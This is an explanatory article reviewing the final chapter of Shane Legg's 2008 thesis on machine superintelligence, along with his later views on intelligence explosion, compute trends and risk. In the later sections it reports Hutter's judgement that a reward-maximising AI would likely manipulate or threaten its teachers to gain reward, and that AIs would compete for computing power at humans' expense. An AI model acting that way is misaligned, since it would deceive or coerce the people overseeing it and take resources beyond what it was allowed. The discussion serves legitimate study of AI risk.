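# The superintelligence outlook in Shane Legg's 2008 thesis "Machine Super Intelligence"

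## The thesis and what its last chapter sets out to show

*Machine Super Intelligence* (2008) is the doctoral thesis of Shane Legg, a New Zealand computer scientist who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Most of it is mathematics about an idealised, perfectly intelligent agent. In the last chapter, Chapter 7, a fourteen-page essay headed "Discussion", Legg asks whether people could build machines far more intelligent than themselves, how they might do it, and whether it is a good idea.

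Legg names no year in the chapter for the arrival of such machines and attaches no probability to it. The year 2028, which people often link with him, comes from later blog posts and interviews. He discusses three routes to such machines (theory, brain simulation and artificial evolution), gives no figure for the speed of any leap from human-level AI to superintelligence, and covers the dangers in under three pages. An undated online summary, also titled *Machine Super Intelligence* and apparently machine-written, wrongly attributes to him four pathways, a leap in "days or hours", and a final third on the problem of control.

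### Legg in 2008

According to a notice for a 2009 talk, posted by estropico (2009), Legg trained in mathematics, worked as a software engineer, mostly for American companies specialising in AI, and returned to academia in 2003 to take a PhD. He did nearly all the research at IDSIA, an AI institute near Lugano in Switzerland, with funding from the Swiss National Science Foundation. His supervisor was Marcus Hutter, whose model of an optimal agent the thesis builds on. Legg defended the thesis at the University of Lugano on 17 June 2008, before a committee that included Hutter and the IDSIA researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. By the time of the 2009 talk, he was a postdoctoral researcher at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit in London.

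Much of the thesis reworks papers that Legg had written with Hutter and others, and the preface sets out who contributed what. Legg writes that the discussion in the last chapter, Chapter 7, "is my own" and had not appeared in print before, so it is evidence of his views rather than Hutter's. The chapter lacks the theorems that support the earlier ones, and the university's notice of the defence, USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), fairly describes the ending as "more speculative".

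### Intelligence as a single number

The chapter depends on Legg's working definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definition combines common features he found in dozens of definitions from psychologists and AI researchers. Nearly all of them describe an individual dealing with an outside situation, most imply a goal, and many stress learning, which implies that the individual does not fully know the situation in advance.

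This definition concerns only results. Legg would still call a machine intelligent if it succeeded across a huge range of problems by looking up answers in an impossibly large table. Consciousness and understanding matter under this definition only as far as they change what the machine can do. A reader who thinks intelligence requires some inner quality will therefore mean something different by "superintelligence" than the last chapter does.

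AIXI, Hutter's optimal agent, is the most extreme case. The agent and its environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well things are going. If the agent knew the exact probability of every response, it could weigh all possible futures by their probability and pick the action with the highest expected total reward. Because a real agent does not know these probabilities, Hutter replaced the known environment with a weighted mixture of all computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Environments with shorter programs get more weight, a mathematical form of Occam's razor, and each new observation shifts weight towards the environments that predicted it.

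Nobody can build AIXI, because it needs unlimited computing power. Legg uses it as a theoretical model of a superintelligent machine, and cites Hutter's proof that agents of this design eventually learn to act optimally in any class of environments where a single agent could do so. In some classes, no agent can. In one example, an agent must choose between two unmarked doors, one leading to permanent reward and the other to permanent misery, and intelligence doesn't help it choose.

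Turning this around gives a measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had already published it, and the thesis repeats it with small changes:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) (upsilon) is its universal intelligence.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward can never exceed 1.
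- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment. Each extra bit of program halves it.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ, somewhere between 0 and 1.

A toy example with two environments shows how the formula behaves. In the first, the agent earns reward by alternating between two buttons. A 3-bit program describes this environment, so its weight is 1/8. The second is a board game that takes 10 bits to describe, so its weight is 1/1024. (Real programs would be much longer.) The example compares a specialist, which plays the board game perfectly and can do nothing else, with a modest generalist.

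| Agent | Reward, buttons | Reward, board game | Score | Score if the two program lengths are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.125 |
| Generalist | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.013 |

The generalist scores about a hundred times higher. If it also learned to play the board game perfectly, its score would rise by less than one per cent. By the same reasoning, the chess computer Deep Blue scores lower than a trivial program that can only predict endless strings of 0s or 1s. Legg concedes that most people would expect the reverse. He argues that any person able to play chess could also handle the trivial patterns, so the odd cases arise only with artificially narrow machines.

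A more serious problem, shown in the last column of the table, is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or strictly on the choice of a "reference machine" that runs the programs. In a language with a built-in command for the board game, that environment would have the shorter program, and the ranking of the two agents would reverse. Legg knew that the choice could change the order of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple.

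Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how bad the effect can get. They proved that with an unlucky choice AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the minimum, while any computable agent can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Their construction gives heavy weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed routine and gives no further reward once it deviates. AIXI then sticks to the routine as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so, and because it never deviates, it never finds out that the penalty isn't real. They also proved that every agent has a property the thesis lists among AIXI's strengths, "Pareto optimality" across all computable environments, which means that no other agent does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one.

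These results seriously weaken the idea that the formula gives one objective score, and Leike and Hutter call AIXI a "relative theory". They weaken Chapter 7 less. Legg mentions there that the measure might be used to evaluate artificially evolved agents, and that proposal would now need a defensible choice of reference machine. But the case that superintelligence is possible rests on the informal definition and on facts about brains and computers, neither of which depends on AIXI being optimal.

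### Two limits on powerful predictors

In Chapter 5 Legg asks how close a real program could come to AIXI. He simplifies the question to predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s, since an agent that seeks future reward has to predict that reward somehow. A predictor succeeds on a sequence if it makes only a finite number of mistakes. Legg allows it unlimited computing time and data, so the results don't depend on hardware speed.

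Theorem 5.3.3 states that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be roughly that complex itself. In the short proof, a program runs any given predictor and outputs the opposite of its prediction at each step. The predictor gets every symbol of the resulting sequence wrong, and the program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence.

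Theorem 5.6.1 shows that, beyond a certain level of complexity, there are predictors that can learn every sequence up to that level, but no proof can establish that any particular program is one of them. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all possible proofs, stop at the first that succeeds, and print the predictor it describes. That program would be a short description of a very powerful predictor, which contradicts the first theorem. The threshold is not large. Legg puts it on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine.

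In its notice, USI concludes that very powerful algorithms "cannot be discovered". Taken alone, that phrase is too strong. The theorem rules out a proof that a given program has this power, but someone could still find the program by experiment, and Legg infers that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. The sequences that cause the difficulty are also peculiar and take an astronomically long time to generate. Legg shows that one small predictor, given enough computing time, can learn all the sequences that programs generate within a generous time limit. So the two theorems count against a short, elegant algorithm that masters everything, but they leave open whether some large and messy system could be far more capable than a person.

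### The mood among researchers

Legg opens Chapter 7 by calling the title of the thesis "deliberately provocative". He writes that superintelligence was "almost taboo" among researchers, who saw it as a subject for science fiction. They assured the public that the most intelligent computer in the world was perhaps as smart as an ant, and that true machine intelligence, if it ever came, was in the distant future.

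Legg's historical explanation begins in the 1960s, when early successes led pioneers to make bold forecasts. His example is Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". When progress proved much slower, funding agencies lost patience and made the cuts that began the so-called AI winter. Expert systems, programs that encode the rules of human specialists, brought a short revival in the early 1980s but had disappointed by the end of the decade. Some researchers dropped the label "artificial intelligence", and their colleagues frowned on talk of human-level machines.

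The outline holds up, but Simon's forecast was less sweeping than the quotation alone suggests. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, traces the quotation to 1960 and notes that Simon was discussing which jobs would remain for people. Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in face-to-face services and in work in rough, unpredictable surroundings. The forecast still failed, since machines could not do all the work people can do by either 1980 or 1985.

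Simon's optimism was not widely shared, either. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, in which 27% expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50. He also finds that the excitement of the 1980s was mostly about commercially useful expert systems, and that few experts after about 1973 thought human-level AI was likely in the medium term. This fits Legg's account that researchers had learned to keep quiet about the field's original aim.

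By 2008 the mood was improving. Legg points to steady progress since the 1990s in areas such as speech recognition and robotics, better funding, and workshops on human-level AI at major conferences. Small conferences had also begun to appear on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of mental tasks. Still, by his account, most researchers remained very sceptical that they would see truly intelligent machines in their lifetime.

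### A deliberately limited claim

Legg aims to show only that the possibility of superintelligence "cannot be completely discounted". He says outright that he is not trying to prove that it will happen, or exactly when. His argument has two premises. The consequences of a superintelligent machine for humanity would be immense, and there is at least a small probability that people could develop intelligent machines in the foreseeable future. Legg concludes that if both are true, researchers should start thinking seriously now about what such machines would be like and what they would mean for humanity.

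Legg keeps to this standard throughout. After going through the possible routes, he says it is impossible to know whether any of them will succeed, and claims only that "it is not obvious that they will all fail". Unlike Simon's forecast, which did not come true by its deadline, Legg's claim has no deadline, so the passage of time alone could not refute it.

The claim is so cautious that it settles little by itself. Legg never says how small a probability would still justify the effort, or how far ahead the "foreseeable future" extends. Someone who put the chance at one in a billion could agree that the possibility cannot be completely discounted and still see no reason to work on it. The argument rests partly on the size of the stakes, but it also requires the reader to believe that at least one route to machine intelligence might work, and Legg spends about half of the chapter on those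 routes.

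## Whether and how superintelligence could be built

Before turning to particular routes, Legg answers people who think that no route could work. In their view a machine is strictly logical, does only what someone programmed it to do, and can never outdo its maker. Legg calls these beliefs "baseless myths" and gives counterexamples from before 2008. Search programs had found engineering designs that their programmers never thought of, chess programs beat the researchers who wrote them, and in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team had worked out a way of playing checkers that cannot lose. (Legg is a little generous about backgammon. He credits a 1995 program with playing better than any human, when it was about level with the best.)

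Other sceptics believe that people have a special ingredient, perhaps consciousness or some quantum effect, that machines lack by definition. Legg admits that nobody can rule this out until someone builds an intelligent machine without it. He considers the idea a form of vitalism, the old belief that living things run on a force outside ordinary physics. He points out that people have often attributed puzzling phenomena to God or magic until somebody worked out the physics. That history is a reason to doubt that a special ingredient exists, though it doesn't disprove it.

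Legg defines intelligence by results, which helps him more here, because something a machine lacks matters only if the lack affects what the machine can do. If it does, there should be some task that machines never manage, and the sceptic should be able to name it.

### Brains compared with computers

Legg argues that if the brain is a machine, it is certainly not the best possible one. He first points to its size: an adult brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 25 watts, which suits an animal that has to carry and feed it. He writes that a large supercomputer of the time could cover the area of two basketball courts and draw 10 megawatts, 400,000 times as much power as a brain.

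Legg's figure of ten megawatts was high for 2008. TOP500, which ranks the world's fastest computers, first published power measurements that June. Its *Highlights* (2008) put the average for the ten fastest machines at 1.32 megawatts, excluding some of the cooling equipment. Supercomputers soon reached Legg's figure, however. Japan's K computer drew 12.66 megawatts in November 2011, according to Data Center Knowledge's *K Computer Still the Most Powerful Supercomputer*. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) lists 42.2 megawatts for LineShine, the Chinese machine at the top of the ranking in 2026.

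Power consumption is a poor measure of relative performance, however, because the brain does far more computation per watt. Legg roughly estimates that the whole brain performs 10^16 operations per second, or about 4 × 10^14 per watt. El Capitan, the American machine in second place, manages about 6 × 10^10 per watt, several thousand times less. Machines can be much bigger than a brain, but they have needed that size partly to make up for their inefficiency.

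Legg then compares axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, with the wires on a microchip. The last two columns of this table correct his figures.

| | Axon | Chip wire, according to Legg | Legg's ratio | More realistic figure | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 1 micrometre | 45 nanometres | 20 | about 80 nanometres (2008) | 12 |
| Signal speed | up to 75 m/s | 300 million m/s | 4 million | 30 million m/s | 400,000 |
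| Frequency | a few hundred hertz at most | 4 billion hertz | 20 million | 1.55 billion hertz (LineShine) | 8 million |

"45 nanometres" was the name of a generation of chips whose narrowest wires were wider than that. Chips today have narrower wires. Signals on a chip travel slower than 300 million metres per second, the speed of light in a vacuum. The insulation around a wire roughly halves signal speed, and electrical resistance slows signals much further in long, thin wires, so the table uses a tenth of the speed of light as an estimate.

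Some processors ran at about 4 billion hertz in 2008, but supercomputer designers have since chosen slower ones. Legg (2009) explained why in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post with his yearly review of predictions, after a reader asked about the brain's low power use. He replied that energy use rises with the square of the frequency, so a designer who cuts the frequency by a factor of 10 can run 100 times as many processor cores on the same energy. Together, the cores do ten times the work if the problem splits into many small parts. The brain's slow neurons save energy in the same way.

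Even with the corrections, chip wires far outperform axons. But Legg chose one of the brain's simplest parts, and he concedes that some people would dispute the comparison. A neuron also combines thousands of inputs and adjusts its connections, which a wire doesn't do. The figures support his cautious conclusion that axons could be better by "at least a few orders of magnitude". He doesn't try to estimate how much more intelligent a brain with better axons would be.

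Legg's last point is that machines could have advantages in software. A basic calculator easily beats the most gifted human at arithmetic, and a machine could use a different specialised method for each kind of problem. It could also copy its knowledge directly into another machine instead of having to teach it. Companies now use this advantage when they train a neural network once, at great expense, and then run thousands of copies with the same abilities.

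Legg adds that machines already carry more and fly higher than any animal, so it would be odd if human intelligence were the upper limit. But he cautions that although superintelligence may be possible in principle, designing it "could be beyond our capabilities". When a reader commenting on the 2009 post asked about a claimed physical limit on computer speed, he replied that what physics permits and what people can build "might be very very different". Any reason to think that people could build superintelligence has to come from the specific routes to building it.

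### Scaling down a theory

One route is to start from AIXI, the optimal agent that nobody can build, and look for a version that runs on real hardware. Legg lists several attempts. AIXItl considers only programs below a set length and running time, but the work still doubles with every extra bit of length. HL(λ), which Legg developed with Hutter in Chapter 6, is a much more modest attempt, a formula that lets a learning program set its own learning rate, which programmers usually tune by hand. In one test, an agent had to cross a grid of 70 squares while a "wind" blew it off course. The agent ended up collecting more reward with the new formula than with a standard method, though each step took about 1.7 times as much computation. Legg says that none of these attempts comes close to the power of AIXI.

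Legg proved in Chapter 5 that no simple program can learn every sequence up to a moderate complexity, so he advised researchers to aim for sequences that a computer could generate with limited time and memory. Nobody knew how best to define that class. Legg thought a breakthrough might be more likely if someone first discovered an elegant algorithm that efficiently predicts many kinds of sequences. The sequences it predicted well would then show which ones count as simple.

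This passage comes closest to what happened. In 2026 the leading general-purpose AI systems are all neural networks. Large language models are neural networks that learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and researchers discovered much of what these models can do by experiment, well ahead of any theory. But Legg did not single out neural networks. He presents them as a route in their own right only in a list of techniques that might "suddenly advance in a dramatic way", along with Bayesian networks, prediction with expert advice and reasoning engines. He also mentions them as something that artificial evolution could work on. AIXI has had less practical effect. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published an approximation that learned to play a simplified Pac-Man, but AIXI is still mainly a tool for theorists.

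### Simulating the brain

Researchers could also start from real brains and work towards a design. Legg describes severe obstacles to this approach. No instrument could show exactly when each neuron in a sizeable piece of brain fired and how the neurons were connected. The wiring in stained slices of tissue looked to him like "an ocean of tangled spaghetti".

Legg argues that people can simulate a system without understanding it. If they reproduce its basic units faithfully and connect them correctly, the simulation will behave like the original. A brain simulation could also leave a lot out, because much of the brain controls functions such as breathing and hunger, and people born without a cerebellum, a large region involved in movement and timing, can still think. He considers the essential parts to be the neocortex, the outer layer that handles perception, language and planning, and two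 smaller structures that it works with.

The neocortex has nearly the same six layers throughout, which suggests that one learning mechanism does many different jobs. Legg cites people blind from birth, whose visual areas help them read braille. He also cites an experiment in which researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, which learned to process them. If the idea is right, researchers have one mechanism to work out instead of dozens. Simulating a brain faithfully is difficult because nobody knows how much of a neuron's chemistry the simulation has to include.

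Two projects made brain simulation look promising in 2008. The Blue Brain team at the Swiss university EPFL said it had accurately modelled a rat's cortical column, a small cylinder of cortex, and aimed to simulate an entire human neocortex. IBM researchers had announced a simulation on the scale of a mouse cortex. It had 8 million neurons and 50 billion synapses (the connections between neurons) and ran at a seventh of real speed.

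Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024 without reaching its goal. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese partners presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It was about the same size as IBM's simulation from 18 years earlier, but had far more biological detail. Earlier in 2025 the MICrONS project had published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with about half a billion synapses. By Legg's count, a human cortex has 200,000 times as many synapses. This work has been useful to neuroscience but has not produced a generally intelligent machine.

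By December 2009, Legg had become less optimistic about this route. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* he doubted that neuroscientists studying the cortex would be much use to AGI efforts for at least five years. He guessed instead that deep belief networks, an early kind of many-layered neural network, and related methods could fill the role of the cortex within ten years. He was betting on the right family of techniques a year and a half after the thesis. He still valued neuroscience for its hints. For example, the brain appears to learn from reward by constantly correcting its predictions of future reward, and he concluded from this that such learning could be part of a working design.

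### Artificial evolution

Natural evolution produced human intelligence, but it had a whole planet and billions of years. Legg suggests several shortcuts for artificial evolution. Nature took about 3 of its 4 billion years to reach multicellular life, a stage that programmers can skip by giving their agents a virtual body. Natural selection also favors animals that spread their genes, whether or not they are clever, while a programmer can select for intelligence directly. Legg proposes basing the selection test on the universal intelligence measure. Agents would start with trivial patterns and gradually face harder problems, while the programmer kept checking that they could still solve the easy ones. Researchers might also start from a rough model of the neocortex and let evolution tune it.

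Legg raised serious objections himself. Nobody knew how well the measure would work as a test of fitness, and with a misleading test even simple problems can become practically unsolvable. Populations also tend to collapse into close relatives of the fittest individual, and then progress stops. To prevent this, a programmer has to judge how different two individuals are, but no general method can decide whether two programs compute the same function. Legg and Hutter's partial remedy keeps a wide spread of fitness scores in the population. Legg thought computing power might be the biggest problem, and suggested volunteers could lend their computers, as they had for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

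Nobody has evolved a general intelligence from scratch, but some other systems now use evolutionary methods. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. Users supply a separate test for each problem, so AlphaEvolve doesn't use the universal intelligence measure. The changes are also informed guesses by a model that has already learned a lot about programming, rather than random mutations as in natural evolution.

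None of the three routes that Legg discussed at length led directly to the AI systems of 2026. This barely weakens his argument, because he claimed only that it was not obvious that these "or other approaches" would all fail. But it suggests that his detailed comments on each route were a poor guide to where progress would come from.

### How much computing power is enough?

Only one calculation in the chapter bears on timing. Legg takes a human cortex to have about 10^14 synapses, and neurons to fire on the order of 100 times per second:

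10^14 synapses × 100 firings per second = 10^16 operations per second

He calls this a crude estimate. It counts each signal arriving at a synapse as one operation. It also assumes that every neuron fires at a rate well above the usual average in the cortex, which makes the result too high. But molecular neuroscientists tended to think the true figure was much larger. A reader of the 2009 post offered a possible reason. If the brain solved some problems through protein folding, a simulation might need a few more orders of magnitude of computing power. Legg replied that quantum effects would not survive in a warm, wet brain. This doesn't address the reader's suggestion, because molecules could do this kind of work without any special quantum effects.

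Legg writes that if the estimate is 100 times too low, the wait for a powerful enough computer will be 10 years. The requirement would then be 10^18 floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). Roadrunner, the fastest machine of 2008, had just reached 10^15, so he expected speeds to double roughly every year.

TOP500 ranks computers by Linpack, a test of solving a huge set of equations in high-precision arithmetic. The K computer was the first to pass 10^16 operations per second, with 1.05 × 10^16 in TOP500's *Highlights* (2011). Ten years after the thesis, the American machine Summit held the record at 1.22 × 10^17 in TOP500's *Highlights* (2018), about an eighth of the higher requirement of 10^18. Frontier, also American, passed 10^18 in TOP500's *Highlights* (2022). insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022) noted that China reportedly already had two machines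 of that class running, one of them for more than a year, but had not submitted them to the ranking. The one-line estimate of 10 years was therefore fairly close to the actual wait of 13 or 14.

In December 2009 Legg made two firmer predictions in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. The fastest computer would reach about 10^18 FLOPS by 2020, and it looked likely to reach 10^20 before 2030, even if growth slowed a little. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2020), the record at the end of 2020 was 4.42 × 10^17 FLOPS, held by Japan's Fugaku. Fugaku also reached 2 × 10^18 on a test that allows lower-precision arithmetic, but Legg had based his prediction on a graph of Linpack scores. By that measure, his 2020 prediction was too high by a factor of about two, or too early by roughly a year and a half.

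The 2030 prediction looks much less likely to come true. LineShine still led the November 2026 list with 2.198 × 10^18 (TOP500, 2026). To reach 10^20 by the end of 2029, the record would have to rise 45-fold in about three years, doubling every six or seven months. Since 2018, each doubling has taken nearly two years. Even with lower-precision arithmetic, El Capitan scored 1.67 × 10^19 (Ferreira, *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally*), a sixth of what Legg expected.

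The ranking has also become a poor guide to the most powerful hardware. Many owners never submit their machines, as The Next Platform (2025) points out, and much of the new hardware goes into AI data centres. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power equals more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to the Chinese news report *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026). One H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, so a cluster of 100,000, the size Elon Musk's company xAI built in 2024, has a theoretical peak of about 10^20. By this looser count, computers reached Legg's figure years early. This count is arguably fairer for a comparison with the brain, since synapses are not high-precision devices.

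None of this tells us when AGI will be built, because there is no formula for converting computing speed into a date. The K computer met the 10^16 estimate in 2011, and nobody knew what program would make it intelligent. Speed alone also leaves out the total computation needed for learning. A brain working at 10^16 operations per second for 20 years performs about 6 × 10^24 operations, and a less efficient learner would need more. Somebody also has to find a method that uses those operations well, and then decide to pay for them. Legg concluded in 2009 that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the main question was "whether we can find the right algorithms". Faster computers help with that search because they let researchers try more ideas, including inefficient ones.

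## What the chapter says about danger, and what Legg said later

The last section of the chapter has the heading "Is building intelligent machines a good idea?" Having argued that some route to machine intelligence might work, Legg asks what would follow if one did. His argument has these steps:

1. Humans dominate life on earth because of their intelligence. They are not the biggest, strongest or fastest animals.
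2. Soon after somebody credibly demonstrates true general intelligence in a machine, people will build a much larger and more powerful one.
3. A machine that outdoes people at every mental task also outdoes them at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" follows.
4. Such intelligence would be a source of enormous power. It could bring unprecedented wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario".
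5. Social and ethical thinking develops more slowly than technology, often only in reaction to problems that a technology has already caused.
6. There is at least a small probability that all this will happen in the foreseeable future.

This is why Legg wants work to start now. If people wait until intelligent machines seem very likely to appear soon, it will be too late to think the issues through.

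### From one machine to an explosion

Legg writes that the larger machine will follow "for sure", which is surprising in such a cautious chapter. He gives no reason, but a plausible one is that investors are more willing to pay for a big machine once a small one works. The history of language models supports his prediction so far. OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion adjustable parameters, in November 2019, and announced GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger, the following May.

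Even so, "for sure" is too strong. The builders of the first generally intelligent machine may already have used the biggest computer they could afford, in which case a much larger one could take years. People might also decide not to build it. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers such reluctance the most likely thing to prevent an intelligence explosion, though still not very likely to do so.

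Legg's account of the intelligence explosion relies on a quotation from the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to far surpass every human intellectual activity could design even better machines, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make. Legg ends the quotation there, with a full stop, but Good's sentence goes on to add the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The cut is unfortunate in a discussion of danger because the omitted words are where Good raised the problem of control.

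Hutter separates a speed explosion, in which computing power grows ever faster, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises rapidly to far above the human level. The usual argument for a speed explosion supposes that researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. Once AIs of human ability do that work, the first doubling still takes two years. But the AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

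2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

In theory, computers become infinitely fast after four years. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent that, and says engineering difficulties may stop the process much earlier. But computers are so far from the physical limits that even a speedup that stopped early could change the world enormously.

Greater speed does not automatically mean greater intelligence, however. If an agent and its surroundings speed up together, the agent notices no difference. If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation, but limited information may still restrict what it can work out. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists a related objection from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. The same problem could slow AI research, since a researcher that thinks a thousand times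 faster still has to wait for experiments to finish.

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence creates another difficulty. Scores lie between 0 and 1 and AIXI has the highest, so intelligence on this scale cannot grow without limit. Hutter compares this to tic-tac-toe, where no amount of computing power can improve on perfect play. But the limit would protect people only if they were already close to it. Hutter doubts that they are, although he can't rule it out. He also suggests that a tiny lead on the scale might decide who survives. He finds it unclear whether the result should be called an "intelligence explosion".

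For Legg's worry to hold, it is enough that machines get well ahead of people before anyone knows how to control them. Their intelligence need not become infinite, or even accelerate smoothly. AI researchers are divided on how quickly machines could pull ahead, and are less certain than Good, who wrote that the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed researchers about the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave a 41–60% chance that this argument is broadly correct, a result that had barely changed since 2016.

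### Is a small probability enough?

Legg's case for preparing against an unlikely event resembles a decision to buy insurance. Preparation is worthwhile if

p × r × L > C

Here p is the probability of a catastrophe, r is the fraction of that probability that early work would remove, L is the size of the loss, and C is the cost of the work. If p and r are both 1% and 8 billion lives are at stake, the expected saving is 800,000 lives. If p is instead one in a billion, the expected saving drops to less than a tenth of a life. The argument therefore works for a small probability, as long as it is not minuscule, and Legg's survey of possible routes makes such a probability plausible.

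Legg says little about r, the amount of good that early work would do. His main reason for starting early is that ethical progress is slow. People debated gender and racial equality for centuries, and many parts of the world still don't accept it. But new technology did not create those disputes, and it's far from clear that an earlier start would have settled them. A better precedent is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms before the technique became widespread. Those biologists already had the technique and knew what they were making rules for, though, while in 2008 nobody knew how a generally intelligent machine would work.

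### What the chapter leaves out

Legg is vague about what the catastrophe would be. He mentions "disaster" and a "nightmare scenario" but never human extinction, and he doesn't describe how a machine's goals could go wrong.

He comes closest in his final paragraph, where he quotes Lord Acton's remark that "absolute power corrupts absolutely". Legg thinks this may be too pessimistic about human nature. He writes that power is neither good nor evil in itself, but that "power amplifies intention". He adds that if there is ever to be "something approaching absolute power", a superintelligent machine would come close, since by definition it could achieve a vast range of goals.

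The phrase about absolute power often appears without its source. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an online introduction from 2016, credits both the phrase and Legg's description of AI as the number one risk of the century to interviews. The description does come from a 2011 interview, but the phrase comes from the thesis.

"Power amplifies intention" makes sense if the machine is a tool that does good or harm depending on its user's intentions. It is less helpful if the machine pursues goals that its makers never intended. Legg could easily have made this point, because he defines intelligence by how well an agent achieves its goals, whatever they are. Hutter made it four years later, when he described two dangers that don't require anyone to have bad intentions. He asked whether a pure reward maximiser such as AIXI would manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more reward, and answered "Likely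 yes." He also expected competition among AIs to favour those that seek more computing power. If they expanded by turning more and more matter into computers, humans would probably have to flee, and eventually even that would fail.

Legg refers readers to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence for work on safety, calling it "perhaps the premier organisation" in the area. The institute was a small American non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Legg lists speakers at its 2007 conference, including Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, as evidence that people had begun to take the subject seriously. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's main researcher, was writing about "Friendly AI", meaning AI that stays safe for humanity however intelligent it becomes. Legg notes that none of Yudkowsky's writings had yet appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed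 journals. He also mentions Nick Hay, a PhD student who was examining whether AIXI theory could help with safety, and hopes that others will take up such research. The institute's Canadian branch awarded Legg a $10,000 prize.

### The Halloween scenario

Sixteen months after his thesis defence, Legg described the danger much more concretely. On 31 October 2009 he spoke to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London, and his last slide had the title "A vision of the early 2020's: the Halloween Scenario". According to Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, Legg made three assumptions about that period:

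- Desktop computers capable of a petaflop (10^15 operations per second) would be widely available.
- AI researchers would have powerful algorithms that explain and replicate deep belief networks.
- Neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward.

Legg concluded that many groups would be working on brain-like designs for AGI, and that some would get promising results and gain access to the supercomputers of the time, which would be a thousand times faster than desktops. But there would be no practical theory of Friendly AI. Wood feared that superintelligence might suddenly appear when someone moved an almost human-level program to one of these supercomputers.

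In the thesis, Legg asserted that scaling would be rapid but didn't explain why. In this scenario, it would be rapid because the larger machine would already exist and the researchers would only need permission to use it.

No such leap happened in the early 2020s. Desktop computers were slower than Legg had assumed. Nvidia's fastest consumer graphics card of 2022 reached about 0.08 petaflops in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, though several times more at lower precision. More importantly, companies were already training their best models on huge clusters, so they had no idle machine a thousand times larger to move them to. Legg was right that many groups would work on related designs, that the most promising would get enormous computers, and that nobody would have a practical theory to guarantee safety.

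Wood thought it would be very hard to redirect research towards Friendly AI, because so many independent groups were working in different countries. He also thought it reckless to assume that AGI would take longer. Dirk Bruere, one of his readers, commented that people could probably create Friendly AI only once they understood AGI, and by then it might be too late.

### Odds of extinction

Legg said something similar in a written interview in 2011. He called AI safety "a bit of a chicken and egg issue" because researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so any abstract analysis of its safety would be "very shaky". He did think they could usefully address some theoretical questions. This view is in some tension with his warning in the thesis about waiting too long. If both points are right, most safety work can only usefully be done after researchers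 understand roughly what they are building and before they finish it, and that period may be short.

The interviewer also asked how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction. Legg put the chance of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%," and did not think anybody had a good estimate. The question assumed that somebody had already built AI badly, so his answer is not an estimate of the overall risk of extinction, though it is easy to misquote as one. If the chance of somebody building AI badly were one in two, the overall risk would be between 2.5% and 25%.

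Legg thought prolonged human suffering was quite unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would probably do it "pretty efficiently". He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens.

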